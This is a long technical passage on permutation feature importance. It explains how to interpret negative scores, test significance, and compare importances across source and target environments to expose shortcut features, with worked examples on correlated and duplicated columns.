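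A zero also doesn't show that the feature is unrelated to the label. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) note that the model may have failed to learn the relationship, or that learning it may not have reduced the loss. For example, the best model under squared loss ignores a feature that affects only how widely the label varies and not its average. They prove that zero importance does imply no association for the best possible model under log loss, provided that the features are independent of one another both overall and among rows with the same label. A model trained on source data will rarely be the best possible model for a shifted target.

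A non-zero importance doesn't show that a feature is directly associated with the label either. In another example from Ewald and colleagues, the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. Each feature is 1 in half of the rows and on its own doesn't help predict the label, but shuffling either one reduces a perfect classifier's accuracy to 50%. Negative values need the same care because b is the slope that remains after accounting for the other features, so a change in a correlated feature can push this feature's importance below zero.

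### Telling chance from reversal

More shuffles can't show whether a negative importance is real, because they don't reduce the error that comes from which rows were sampled. Suppose S is unrelated to the label, as in target B, and the sample has 1,000 rows. By chance, S will agree with the label slightly more or less than half the time, which moves the importance up or down by about 0.009 (one standard deviation). After 100 shuffles, an importance of −0.009 would be ten standard errors below zero if the analyst counted only the shuffling error, but another 1,000 rows might well give +0.009.

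The T-cell study tested its scores with a one-tailed t-test on five shuffles per parameter. This test accounts only for the randomness of the shuffling. It was probably a test only for positive values, since the authors believed negative ones were impossible. If so, it also couldn't detect a reversal, however large.

The early significance test for random forests had a similar flaw. Breiman and Cutler divided each importance by a standard error to get a z-score. According to *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest* (2014), Strobl and Zeileis showed that these scores grow with the square root of the number of trees, so an analyst could make a feature significant by growing a larger forest on the same data. The test also lost power as the sample grew, and it never became popular.

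To account for chance in the choice of test rows, the analyst can use the previous section's interval, which is based on row-by-row loss differences, or resample the rows with replacement and repeat the calculation. If a patient can appear in several rows, the analyst should resample patients instead, because rows from the same patient are not independent.

Such an interval remains valid when the test data are shifted. Fisher and colleagues show that their estimate is unbiased and approximately normal in large samples if the model is fixed and the rows are drawn independently from a single distribution, which need not be the training distribution. Target rows played no part in training, so they satisfy the fixed-model requirement more safely than source rows do.

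The number of rows needed to detect a negative importance depends on the strength of the reversal. When S is right in 20% of rows, as in target C, 100 rows would typically be enough for a 95% interval entirely below zero. A weaker reversal, with S right in 45% of rows, has an importance of −0.016, and an analyst would need about 2,400 rows for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Retraining instead tests whether the training method tends to produce models with this problem. If a column is pure noise, each retrained linear model will give it a small coefficient with a random sign, so its importance in the target will be negative for some models and positive for others. If the source has a strong spurious correlation that reverses in the target, nearly all the retrained models will have a negative importance for that feature. But agreement between models is weak evidence if they are all evaluated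 on the same target rows, because chance patterns in those rows affect every model's result. The analyst should therefore resample the target rows as well.

The corrected t-test that Burk and colleagues offer for repeated retraining does not apply directly to a separate target sample, because its correction assumes that training and test rows come from repeated splits of the same dataset.

*Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests* (2019) tests a feature by retraining. It trains one set of trees on the original data and another on data with random values for that feature, then compares the two sets' errors on a separate test sample. If the test sample consisted of target rows, this comparison would show whether training with the real feature made the forest worse there. It could make the forest worse even if the feature's signal had only vanished in those rows, in which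 case ordinary permutation importance would be zero.

### Checking many features at once

A table with many columns will produce some convincing negative importances by chance. If a model uses 100 features that are all unrelated to the label in the target, about five of their 95% intervals will exclude zero, and about half of those will lie entirely below zero. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of features. If each of the 100 features behaved like S in the sample of 1,000 rows, the correction would move the cut-off for a convincing negative from about −0.018 to about −0.031.

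Burk and colleagues distinguish between confirming a finding and exploring. Bonferroni-Holm limits the chance of even one false positive, which suits confirmation. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features, which is often enough for exploration. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore seems reasonable for listing suspect columns, and Bonferroni-Holm for deciding which suspicions are strong enough to justify changing a model already in use.

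*On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) accounts for the number of features without a separate correction. The method records the highest importance of any feature in each of many random permutations, then counts a feature as significant only if its importance exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima. To look for reversals, one could record the lowest importance in each permutation instead.

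*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* used a strict test of feature importance in two experiments. The researchers fitted a linear model to data from 80% of participants and measured importance on the other 20%, shuffling each feature 30 times. They repeated this so that each participant was in the test group once. A feature counted as significant only if its average importance passed a Bonferroni-corrected threshold in all five test groups. The equivalent rule for a reversal would require the importance to be below a negative threshold in every group.

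### Tests that treat negative values as noise

Several popular tests use the negative scores to estimate how much importance varies by chance. They assume that no feature has a truly negative importance, which is usually reasonable on source data but false when a feature's relationship with the label reverses in the target data.

The simplest version is a rule from Strobl and colleagues. It takes the most negative importance in the table, drops the minus sign to get a threshold, and treats any feature with an importance below that threshold as possible noise. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, object that the threshold depends on a single score and becomes more extreme as the number of variables grows. A shift makes this problem much worse. If the four rows of the table above were four features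 of one model, the reversed feature's score of −1 would set the threshold at 1. The rule would then treat both the feature with an importance of 0.5 and the reversed feature itself as possible noise.

Janitza and colleagues collect every score that is zero or below, add a copy of each negative score with its sign changed, and treat the combined set as the distribution of scores for irrelevant features. A feature's p-value is the share of this set that exceeds the feature's importance. The method needs only two forests, so it is practical for genetic data with thousands of columns, most of them irrelevant.

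The mirroring works only if chance scores are symmetric around zero, and the usual random forest scores are not. When Janitza and colleagues shuffled the labels of five cancer datasets so that no gene had any real effect, they found many small negative scores and a few large positive ones. They suspect this happens because the trees share training rows. If a gene happens to separate the classes in those rows, many trees will use it and it will repeatedly score well. They instead split the data in half, train a forest on each half, and measure importance on the other half, so that the two forests share no training rows.

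With 100 genes and no real effects, a test at the 5% level based on the usual scores flagged about 10% of genes, while the split version flagged about 5%. The paper advises caution when there are fewer than 200 features, strong correlations or many real effects, because there may be too few negative scores to mirror. In its hardest setting, with 100 correlated features, about 70 scores were zero or below on average, and the test still worked well.

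In a shifted target, real reversals would distort the p-values of other features. Suppose there are 100 negative scores, 90 from irrelevant features and ten from strongly reversed ones. Mirroring them gives a set of 200, and the top 5% are the ten reversed scores with their signs changed. A stable feature would have to score higher than at least one of these to get a p-value below 0.05. The reversed features themselves would have p-values close to 1, so the test would rank them last.

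### Tests that shuffle the labels

Altmann and colleagues' method computes p-values without relying on negative scores. It repeatedly shuffles the labels, trains a new forest and records each feature's importance. A feature's p-value is the share of these importances that exceed its original one. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* notes that shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between features. To save time, the analyst can run fewer shuffles and fit a standard distribution, such as the normal, to the results. In tests by Janitza and colleagues, the version without a fitted distribution had a false-positive rate close to 5%, while fitting a normal distribution made the test too conservative when there were thousands of features.

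Altmann and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 rounds, but Wright warns in the documentation for the R package ranger (*importance pvalues*) that precise p-values need far more. The package adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of each p-value so that none is zero. With 100 rounds, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for 100 features requires 0.0005, which would take at least 1,999 rounds.

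The method has a different weakness when the data are shifted. Forests trained on shuffled labels make little consistent use of any feature, whereas the source model may rely on one heavily. If that feature is unrelated to the label in the target, b in the formula 2βbV varies around zero by chance, and the importance varies in proportion to β. In a linear model with 1,000 training rows and variables scaled to a variance of 1, shuffled labels would give coefficients of around 0.03. If the real coefficient is 0.3, the real model's importance will vary roughly ten times as much as the shuffled-label models' importance. An analyst who compared the two would mistake chance variation for a reversal.

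Keeping the source model and shuffling only the target's labels would avoid this mismatch, but it would test the wrong hypothesis. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* explains that shuffling the labels corresponds to assuming that the label is independent of all the features together. That assumption is false in a target where the stable features still predict the label, whether or not the suspect feature has reversed. An interval based on differences in loss between the original target rows and the same rows with one feature shuffled tests that feature while preserving the other features' links to the label.

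## How does comparing importances across environments reveal shortcut features?

A shortcut feature helps a model in the source environment but is useless or harmful in environments where its relationship to the label no longer holds. Its permutation importance should therefore be positive on source data and zero or negative on data from those environments. To detect this change, the analyst computes the same model's importances separately in each environment and compares them.

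### The procedure

1. Train the classifier once on source data, then freeze it, including its preprocessing and its decision threshold.
2. Choose one score and one number of repeats for all environments.
3. Compute every feature's importance on held-out source rows.
4. Compute the importances again on labelled rows from each target, shuffling each column only among that target's rows.
5. Subtract each feature's source importance from its target importance, and put a confidence interval around the difference.

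*Validating Machine Learning Models Against the Saline Test Gold Standard* applies the same general approach to a hormonal disorder. It trains models on one source dataset, then shuffles features separately in data from sites in South Korea and mainland China.

Freezing the model ensures that only the data can differ between environments. Refitting the scaling or the imputation of missing values on target rows changes the model too. Models that keep learning have the same problem. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) tracks importances along a stream of data. When the researchers switched the labeling rule after 10,000 rows, the importances shifted immediately. But the method explains models that update as the stream arrives, so a shift can reflect what the model has just learned as well as a change in the data.

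The interval has to account for randomness in both the choice of rows and the shuffling. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick, 2019) gives a formula for such an interval, but it counts every repeat of every row as a separate observation, which makes the interval too narrow when there are many repeats. Averaging each row's repeats before computing the interval avoids this.

If the source and target rows are independent samples, the squared standard error of the difference in importance is the sum of the two squared standard errors. A feature whose importance is clearly above zero in the source but not in the target hasn't necessarily changed, because a small target sample can produce the same result. In the running example, C1 has an importance of 0.078 in source environment A. With only 30 rows from a target identical to A, its 95% interval would typically run from −0.009 to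 0.165.

### The running example in all three environments

The majority vote of C1, C2 and S has an accuracy of 0.64 + 0.32s, where s is the share of rows in which S equals the label. Shuffled values of S are right half the time in every environment, so accuracy after the shuffle is always 0.80. The importance of S is therefore

0.64 + 0.32s − 0.80 = 0.32(s − 0.5)

C1 decides the vote only when C2 and S disagree, which happens in 0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.8 − 0.6s of rows. In those rows the vote is right 80% of the time with the real values of C1 and 50% of the time with shuffled ones. The importance of C1 is therefore

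0.3(0.8 − 0.6s) = 0.24 − 0.18s

| | A (source) | B (target) | C (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S equals the label | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 0.928 | 0.80 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy after shuffling S | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Importance of S | 0.128 | 0 | −0.096 |
| Accuracy after shuffling C1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Importance of C1 | 0.078 | 0.15 | 0.204 |

S is the most important feature in A, useless in B and harmful in C. With 1,000 rows from each environment, the drop in its importance from A to B has a 95% interval of 0.105 to 0.151, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

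C1's importance also changes, even though C1 equals the label in 80% of rows in every environment. It is 2.6 times as large in C as in A because S fails in C. C2 and S disagree in 26% of rows in A but 68% in C, so C1 decides the prediction far more often in C. An analyst who flagged every feature whose importance changed would flag all three features. Here, the direction of the change separates S from the stable features.

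For comparisons across environments, the difference between shuffled and original error is a safer measure than Fisher and colleagues' ratio of shuffled to original error. For C1, the ratio falls from 2.08 in A to 1.69 in C because the original error rate rises from 0.072 to 0.296. This makes C1 seem to be losing importance, even though it is a stable feature.

### Leaving out each environment in turn

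An analyst with labelled data from several environments can train a model on all but one, then compare feature importances on held-out rows from the training environments with importances in the environment left out. The analyst repeats this until each environment has been left out once. With two environments, this means swapping their roles, as *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline* (Hüppi, Langer and Vieira, 2026) did with two cohorts of older adults.

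The running example gives the following results when the classifier is the best one for its two training environments combined.

| Trained on | Left out | S, training environments | S, left-out environment | C1, training environments | C1, left-out environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 0.064 | −0.096 | 0.114 | 0.204 |
| A and C | B | 0.016 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.15 |
| B and C | A | 0.048 | −0.128 | 0.123 | 0.222 |

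S always has positive importance in the training environments and never in the one left out. This holds even in the last row, where the environment left out is A, the one in which S predicts the label best. Across B and C together, S equals the label in only 35% of rows, so the classifier learns to treat S as evidence for the opposite label, and in A that opposite label is wrong 90% of the time.

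The 0.016 in the middle row would be hard to tell from zero with 1,000 rows of data. It is the average of 0.128 in environment A and −0.096 in environment C, so it is useful to compute importances separately for each training environment too.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used leave-one-out training to study classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. Ordinary cross-validation on a collection of 18 datasets gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. To find the features responsible, Fomin took a linear classifier and divided each feature's coefficient with one dataset left out by its coefficient with all of them. The lowest of these ratios is the feature's retention score. A score near 1 means the coefficient barely depends on any one dataset, while a score that is negative or far below 1 indicates a probable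 shortcut. Depending on the language model, 28% to 44% of the top features were probable shortcuts.

Retention scores need no labels beyond those used in training, but they show only that the training data are inconsistent about a feature, not how much relying on it harms performance in a new environment. Both approaches also evaluate a training method rather than a particular deployed model. If a hospital already uses a model trained on A, B and C together, that model is not among the three in the table.

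### What the patterns can mean

A shortcut is only one explanation for a fall in importance, and a steady importance doesn't rule one out.

| Source to target | Explanation that concerns the feature's link to the label | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to zero | The link has vanished, as for S in B | The column varies little or not at all in the target; the base rate is much more extreme; the sample is small; opposite links in two subgroups cancel |
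| Positive to negative | The link has reversed, as for S in C | Chance; a change in a correlated feature; a column coded the other way round in the target |
| Steady and positive | The link holds | The feature is a shortcut that hasn't broken in this target |
| Positive and rising | The link has grown stronger | Another feature has failed, as for C1; the column varies more in the target; the base rate is closer to one half |
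| Near zero throughout | None visible | The model ignores the column; other columns carry the same information; the column is constant within each environment |

A feature's importance can fall because its values vary less in the new data, which is easy to overlook. For a linear model, the importance 2βbV is proportional to V, the feature's variance in the new data, so halving the standard deviation cuts the importance to a quarter even if the slope b is the same. Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, tested appendicitis models from a hospital in Regensburg on children treated in Düsseldorf. Among children with recorded values, 46.3% in Regensburg had enteritis and 14.5% had a bowel obstruction, but none in Düsseldorf had either. Because the recorded Düsseldorf values don't vary, shuffling them would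 change nothing, and the resulting zero importance would not be evidence that the features' links to appendicitis had broken. Comparing each column's spread in the source and target data quickly reveals this problem.

The base rate, the share of rows with label 1, has a less obvious effect. Suppose a target differs from A only in that 10% of labels are 1 instead of 50%. S still equals the label in 90% of rows, and the vote is still right in 92.8%. But most rows now have the label 0, and so most values of S are 0. A shuffled value is therefore more likely to match the label by luck. For a base rate of π, the importances under accuracy are

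S: 0.512π(1 − π)

C1: 0.312π(1 − π)

At a 10% base rate, they are 0.046 and 0.028, compared with 0.128 and 0.078 in A. Both importances have fallen by 64%, although neither feature's reliability has changed. When every feature's importance falls by the same proportion, the base rate may therefore be responsible. Importance measured by AUROC falls less, from 0.174 to 0.135 for S.

The analyst can remove the effect by randomly discarding rows of the more common class until the target's base rate matches the source's, and then shuffling. In this example, that restores both importances exactly. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) made the same adjustment to the overall score of a fake-news classifier. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.991 to 0.807 on articles about new topics, where 11.9% were fake instead of 46.1%. With the base rates matched, F1 was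 0.943, so most of the fall came from the change in base rate and not from the model's ability to separate the classes. However, matching discards data. If the source's base rate is 50%, a target with 1,000 rows and 100 positives shrinks to 200 rows.

In *Developing an Electroencephalography-Based Model for Predicting Response to Antidepressant Medication*, the drop in balanced accuracy from shuffling each of 152 features ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 points in the source cohort and from −0.2 to 3.7 points in an external one. Chance alone could explain the slightly negative values.

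### Shuffling within, across and between environments

Step 4 takes the replacement values from the same environment as the rows the model is scoring. An analyst could instead shuffle the column across the pooled rows of all environments, or replace its values with draws from one other environment.

In the running example, the source of the replacement values makes no difference, because S is 1 in half of the rows in every environment. Keeping each environment's scores separate does matter. If the analyst pools equal numbers of rows from A, B and C and computes one importance per feature, C1 gets 0.144 and S gets 0.011, so S looks negligible even though it is the model's largest problem.

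Importance estimates are less precise when they are computed separately for each environment. In *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) shuffle features within subgroups of rows and show that the subgroup importances can be averaged, weighted by number of rows, to give an overall importance. They also prove that for a feature independent of the others, the estimate from a subgroup with n_k of the n rows has n/n_k times the variance of the estimate from the whole table. With ten hospitals of equal size, each hospital's standard error for such a feature is about 3.2 times the pooled one.

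When a feature's distribution differs between groups, pooled shuffling also creates rows that don't occur. In an example from Molnar and colleagues, a feature averages 0 in one group and 4 in the other, so many rows in the first group receive values that never occur in that group. The model has to extrapolate to these rows, and the importance partly measures how badly it extrapolates.

Draws from another environment have a further effect, which a linear model makes plain. Let m and V be the feature's mean and variance in the target, and m′ and V′ its mean and variance in the environment that supplies the replacements. If the model's errors in the target average to zero, the change in squared loss is

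2βbV + β²(V′ − V) + β²(m′ − m)²

The first term is the ordinary importance within the target. The other two depend only on how the feature's distribution differs between the environments, whatever its link to the label. For example, with β = V = V′ = 1 and a reversed slope of b = −0.5, shuffling within the target gives an importance of −1, a negative value that indicates the reversal. If the two environments' means are 2 apart, replacements from the other environment add 4, and the resulting importance of 3 makes the feature look very useful. Shuffling within the target is therefore the right default for finding reversals. Replacements from another environment are better for measuring how strongly predictions respond to a shift in the feature, and Vlontzos and colleagues use them this way in their Normalised Sensitivity Ratio.

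### The site code problem

Shuffling within environments fails for a column that is constant in each environment. Reordering identical values leaves the table unchanged, so the score doesn't change and the importance is exactly zero for any model and scoring metric.

Suppose a model is trained on data from two hospitals of equal size. At the first, 80% of patients have the disease, and at the second, 20% do. The model uses only the site code, predicting disease for everyone at the first hospital and for no one at the second, so it is 80% accurate at both.

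| How the analyst replaces the site code | Accuracy afterwards | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle within each hospital | 0.80 | 0 |
| Shuffle across the pooled table | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Use the other hospital's code | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The procedure that exposed S would miss a model's complete dependence on an environment-specific feature that is constant within each environment. Examples are calendar year when the environments are years, and scanner model or software version when each hospital has only one. The procedure can also miss most of a model's dependence on a column that varies only a little within each environment, such as a patient identifier drawn from a narrow range.

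Pooled shuffling detects the model's reliance on the code but can't show that the reliance is a mistake, because the two hospitals have different disease rates and the code improves predictions at both. The reliance becomes a problem at a third hospital, whose code the model has never seen. The analyst can simulate this by holding a hospital out of training and giving its patients each of the known codes in turn. If 20% of these patients have the disease, the model is 20% accurate with the first hospital's code and 80% accurate with the second's. The analyst has good reason to distrust the column because accuracy depends so heavily on an arbitrary choice of code.

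Before relying on within-environment importances, an analyst should list the columns that are constant or nearly constant in each environment and test them separately.

### What the target data must provide

Permutation importance requires labels for the target rows, a caveat listed in the XMLX lecture slides on explainable machine learning. This is often the hardest requirement to meet in a new environment. For example, a hospital that has just adopted a readmission model has to wait to learn who is readmitted. Without labels, we can measure only how many predictions change when a feature is shuffled, and for S that number is the same in A, B and C.

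The further the link has decayed, the fewer rows an analyst needs to detect the fall in S's importance. An analyst needs about 70 rows from each environment for an 80% chance of detecting the fall between A and B. If S were still right in 80% of the target's rows, its importance would be 0.096 instead of 0.128, and the analyst would need about 1,000 rows from each.

The shortcut must also fail in the target environment. If S equals the label in 90% of rows there too, its importance is 0.128 again and the comparison doesn't reveal the shortcut. More rows don't help, and a target that seems very different may not help either. Verma tested the fake-news classifier on later articles and on new topics. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964 on later articles, but fell to 0.9475 on new topics. Verma attributes this to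 the classifier's reliance on publishers' house styles, which were stable over the period. That was a text classifier, but a model trained on hospital tables could behave the same way. A model that relies on weekend triage would pass a test on next year's patients if the hospital kept its triage rules.

Choosing the target therefore requires guessing which links might be fragile. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) notes that explanations of a single trained model are not meant to detect distribution shift, so the user has to judge whether a suspicious relationship will stay stable in use. Comparing environments replaces part of that judgement with evidence, but only for the environments compared. For the readmission model, a partner hospital with different weekend staffing is a more useful comparison than several hospitals with the same staffing.

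### Why comparing training and held-out importances is not enough

Analysts already make a similar comparison within one environment, between training rows and held-out rows. In *PFI*, Dankers uses it to detect overfitting in a gradient-boosting model (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the last) on artificial data with four features. Even for a well-tuned model, feature importance, measured as the ratio of shuffled to original loss, ranged from 1.1 to 4 on training rows and from 1 to 2.4 on test rows. When Dankers made the model overfit, the training importances covered a much wider range, while the test importances barely changed.

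XMLX calls the chance patterns behind this gap spurious correlations. This can be confusing because S is spurious in a different sense, as its link to the label holds throughout A. With a large training sample, S has an importance of about 0.128 on both training and held-out rows, so comparing the two doesn't reveal a problem.

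## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

In the running example, C1, C2 and S are independent of one another given the label, and every combination of their values occurs in the source. Real tables seldom meet these conditions. Two columns may record the same quantity, or an analyst may have computed one column from several others. Shuffling one column leaves the columns correlated with it unchanged, and permutation importance can then mislead in three ways. A feature the model depends on can score zero because another column carries the same information. A feature can score too high because the shuffled rows are unlike anything in the training data. And when one feature's link to the label fails, the scores can lead an analyst to blame a correlated feature instead.

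### Masking

Suppose the table contains three identical copies of S, and the classifier splits S's weight equally among them. Each copy contributes 0.73 to the log-odds instead of 2.20, and the predictions stay the same. Shuffling one copy flips its value in half of the rows, but in those rows the three copies still add up to a net 0.73 in the direction of S's real value. S affects the prediction only when C1 and C2 disagree and cancel out, and 0.73 is then enough to decide it. Shuffling one copy therefore changes no predictions, so each copy's importance, measured by accuracy, is exactly zero in all three environments.

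| | A (source) | B (target) | C (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one copy shuffled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, all three shuffled together | 0.128 | 0 | −0.096 |
| Log loss, one copy shuffled | 0.036 | −0.122 | −0.242 |
| Log loss, all three shuffled together | 0.457 | 0 | −0.343 |

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such features masked in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*. Because of masking, comparing importance between environments doesn't reveal the copies of S. The classifier's accuracy falls from 0.928 in A to 0.704 in C, yet when importance is measured by accuracy, the copies look like columns that the model ignores. Counting how many predictions change after a shuffle normally identifies ignored columns, but it doesn't help here because shuffling a copy changes no predictions. The only hint is the indirect one that C1 and C2 become more important from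 A to C and no column becomes less important.

Log loss is more sensitive, but its values are hard to interpret. In A, the importances of the three copies add up to less than a quarter of the increase in log loss from shuffling all three together. In B, each copy has a negative importance, even though S's link to the label has vanished there rather than reversed. Shuffling one copy makes it partly cancel the other two, which shrinks S's contribution to the prediction. That contribution is pure noise in B, so log loss falls. The rule that a vanished link gives an importance of zero therefore fails for duplicated columns.

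Masking also occurs in real data. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest trained on measurements of breast tumours classifies 97% of test rows correctly, but shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training rows by at most 1.2 percentage points. On the test rows, the changes look random. Many of the features are strongly correlated, and a new forest trained on only one feature from each cluster was also 97% accurate.

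Masking depends on the model as well as the data. A random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so it tends to spread its splits over correlated columns. If a model used only one of those columns, that column would get the full importance.

In a linear model, a column's importance can fall quickly when it has duplicates. If k identical columns share a coefficient β equally, each has a coefficient of β/k, and the formula for training rows gives each an importance of 2β²V/k², where V is the column's variance. With three copies, each has a ninth of the importance a single column would have had, and their total is a third of it.

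A feature correlated with others can have a low importance because the classifier hardly uses it, rather than because of masking. Zhou and colleagues trained a forest to tell three varieties of wheat apart from seven measurements of the kernels. One of these, compactness, is 4π times the kernel's area divided by the square of its perimeter, and its importance was close to zero. Zhou and colleagues consider this too low, because compactness on its own helps to distinguish the varieties. But a forest that already has area and perimeter may hardly use compactness, and then an importance near zero is correct. In contrast, the classifier with three copies of S does use the copies, but their importances under accuracy are the same as if it didn't.

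### Inflation by extrapolation

When one copy of S is shuffled, the copies disagree in half of the resulting rows, which never happens in real data. The log-odds classifier still makes sensible predictions on these rows because it only adds up contributions. Suppose a second classifier stores the correct majority vote for each of the eight combinations that do occur and predicts 0 for everything else. The two classifiers agree on real rows in every environment. But after one copy is shuffled, the second classifier predicts 0 on all the rows where the copies disagree and is right on only half of them. In A, its accuracy falls from 0.928 to 0.714, so each copy has an importance of 0.214, which is more than S had as a single column. In C, each copy has an importance of 0.102, even though S is harmful there.

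The two classifiers differ only in how they extrapolate, that is, in their predictions for combinations of values that are rare or absent in the training data. Shuffling a feature that is correlated with others makes such combinations common. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) points out that shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also records sex produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

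Columns computed from other columns are especially prone to this. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from gamma-ray astronomy, where one feature of each image is a density, defined as the logarithm of the image's size divided by its width times its length. Shuffling any one of the four columns breaks that equation in almost every row.

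Hooker and Mentch measured the resulting error in a simulation. The label is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 have a coefficient of 1, x6 has a coefficient of 0, and x7 to x10 have coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coefficients alone determine the correct order of importance. The features are independent except for x1 and x2, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9. For each setting, they generated 50 datasets of 2,000 rows and compared random forests, small neural networks and linear models.

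On a scale from 1 (least important) to 10, features x1 to x5 should tie at an average rank of 6, with x9 at 9 and x10 at 10. Without the correlation, all three model types produced the correct order. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9. The linear models kept the correct order because they had estimated the coefficients accurately.

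In a second run, Hooker and Mentch reduced the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so that their correct average rank was 4, and varied both the correlation and the number of rows. With few rows, even a weak correlation made the pair rank above x3, x4 and x5. Adding rows corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, adding rows reduced the error, but the pair's average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

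A simpler case from the same paper shows why forests make this error. The label is x1 plus noise, and x2 has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. On a plot of x1 against x2, the real rows lie close to the diagonal. Each tree cuts the plot into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average label of the training rows in a leaf. Suppose a row has a value of 0.1 for both features and shuffling changes x2 to 0.9. The label should still be about 0.1, but there are no training rows near that corner of the plot, so the leaf that covers it contains rows from one end of the diagonal or the other. The tree's prediction is about right if those rows come from the low end, but too high if they come from the high end. The forest averages trees of both sorts, so its prediction rises with x2, and shuffling x2 increases the loss.

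This explains the importance of an irrelevant feature, but not why x1 and x2 both become more important in the larger simulation, where they have equal effects. Hooker and Mentch suggest that a correlated pair has a stronger combined signal, so the trees split on at least one of them more often.

Neural networks err less systematically. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data like the simpler case's, their predictions differed from one another much more at points far from the diagonal. This variation increases the loss after a shuffle and makes the features look more important.

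Hooker and Mentch also found a large discrepancy in real data, using a random forest trained to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance, but quite low when they retrained the forest with that column shuffled. Selecting features by ordinary permutation importance might have kept temperature and dropped the year. Extrapolation can't explain the whole gap, though, because the two rankings measure different things. Temperature probably shares information with the season and the month, and a retrained forest can use those columns instead.

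When features are correlated, shuffling can give a high importance to a feature that is independent of the label. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, the label Y and the feature X1 are independent, each with variance 1. X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model predicts X1 − X2. On real rows the prediction is always 0, so the squared loss is 1. After X1 is shuffled, the prediction is the difference between two independent values, which has variance 2. The loss rises to 3, so X1 has an importance of 2.

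The result would be the same in any environment where the two columns match and have a variance of 1. An analyst comparing environments would see a steady positive importance, which is normally evidence that the feature's link to the label has held, even though there was never a link. Few training methods would produce exactly this model, but least squares can give two nearly identical columns large coefficients with opposite signs. The importance grows with the square of the coefficient, so X1 would have an importance of 200 in a model that predicts 10(X1 − X2).

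### Misplaced blame

A change in one feature's link to the label can alter the importance of features correlated with it. This happens even in a linear model, where extrapolation causes no trouble. Suppose X1 and X2 each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A model predicts X1 + 2X2, which was correct in the source. In the target, the label equals X1 alone, so X2 no longer contributes to it, while X1 contributes as before.

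On target rows, the model's error is X1 − (X1 + 2X2) = −2X2, which gives a squared loss of 4. Replacing X1 with a shuffled value X1′ changes the error to X1 − 2X2 − X1′. The shuffled value is independent of the other two terms, so the new loss is

Var(X1 − 2X2) + Var(X1′) = (1 + 4 − 4 × 0.9) + 1 = 2.4

The importance of X1 is therefore 2.4 − 4 = −1.6. Shuffling X2 changes the error from −2X2 to −2X2′, which has the same variance, so the loss stays at 4 and the importance of X2 is 0.

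In the source, the formula 2β²V gave importances of 2 for X1 and 8 for X2. The importance of X1 is now negative, which looks as if its link to the target has reversed. The importance of X2 is now zero, which looks like the milder problem of a link that has vanished. An analyst who removed X1 because of its negative importance would remove the feature that still works.

The formula 2βbV from the section on negative values explains the result. Subtracting the rest of the model from the label leaves X1 − 2X2, and b is the slope of this remainder on X1. The term 2X2 is now all excess, and it lowers b because X2 tends to be high when X1 is high. With a correlation of ρ, b is 1 − 2ρ and the importance of X1 is 2(1 − 2ρ), which is negative whenever ρ exceeds 0.5.

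Replacing a feature with its mean, the second check from that section, does better in this example:

| Correlation | Shuffle X1 | Shuffle X2 | Replace X1 with its mean | Replace X2 with its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 0.9 | −1.6 | 0 | −2.6 | −4 |

Each entry is the change in loss. Replacing X2 with its mean removes the error, so no other replacement can reduce the loss further. For a linear model, this holds whenever a single feature's contribution has vanished and the others are still correct, but not when the contribution has reversed. Suppose the model predicts 4X1 + 2X2 and the target label is 4X1 − 2X2, with a correlation of 0.9 as before. The original loss is 16. Replacing X2, the reversed feature, lowers it to 4, but replacing X1 lowers it to 3.2.

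Duplicated columns produce the same confusion about signs. If k identical columns share a coefficient β, and the slope that was β in the source is b in the target, each copy has an importance of

(2β/k)(b − β(k − 1)/k)V

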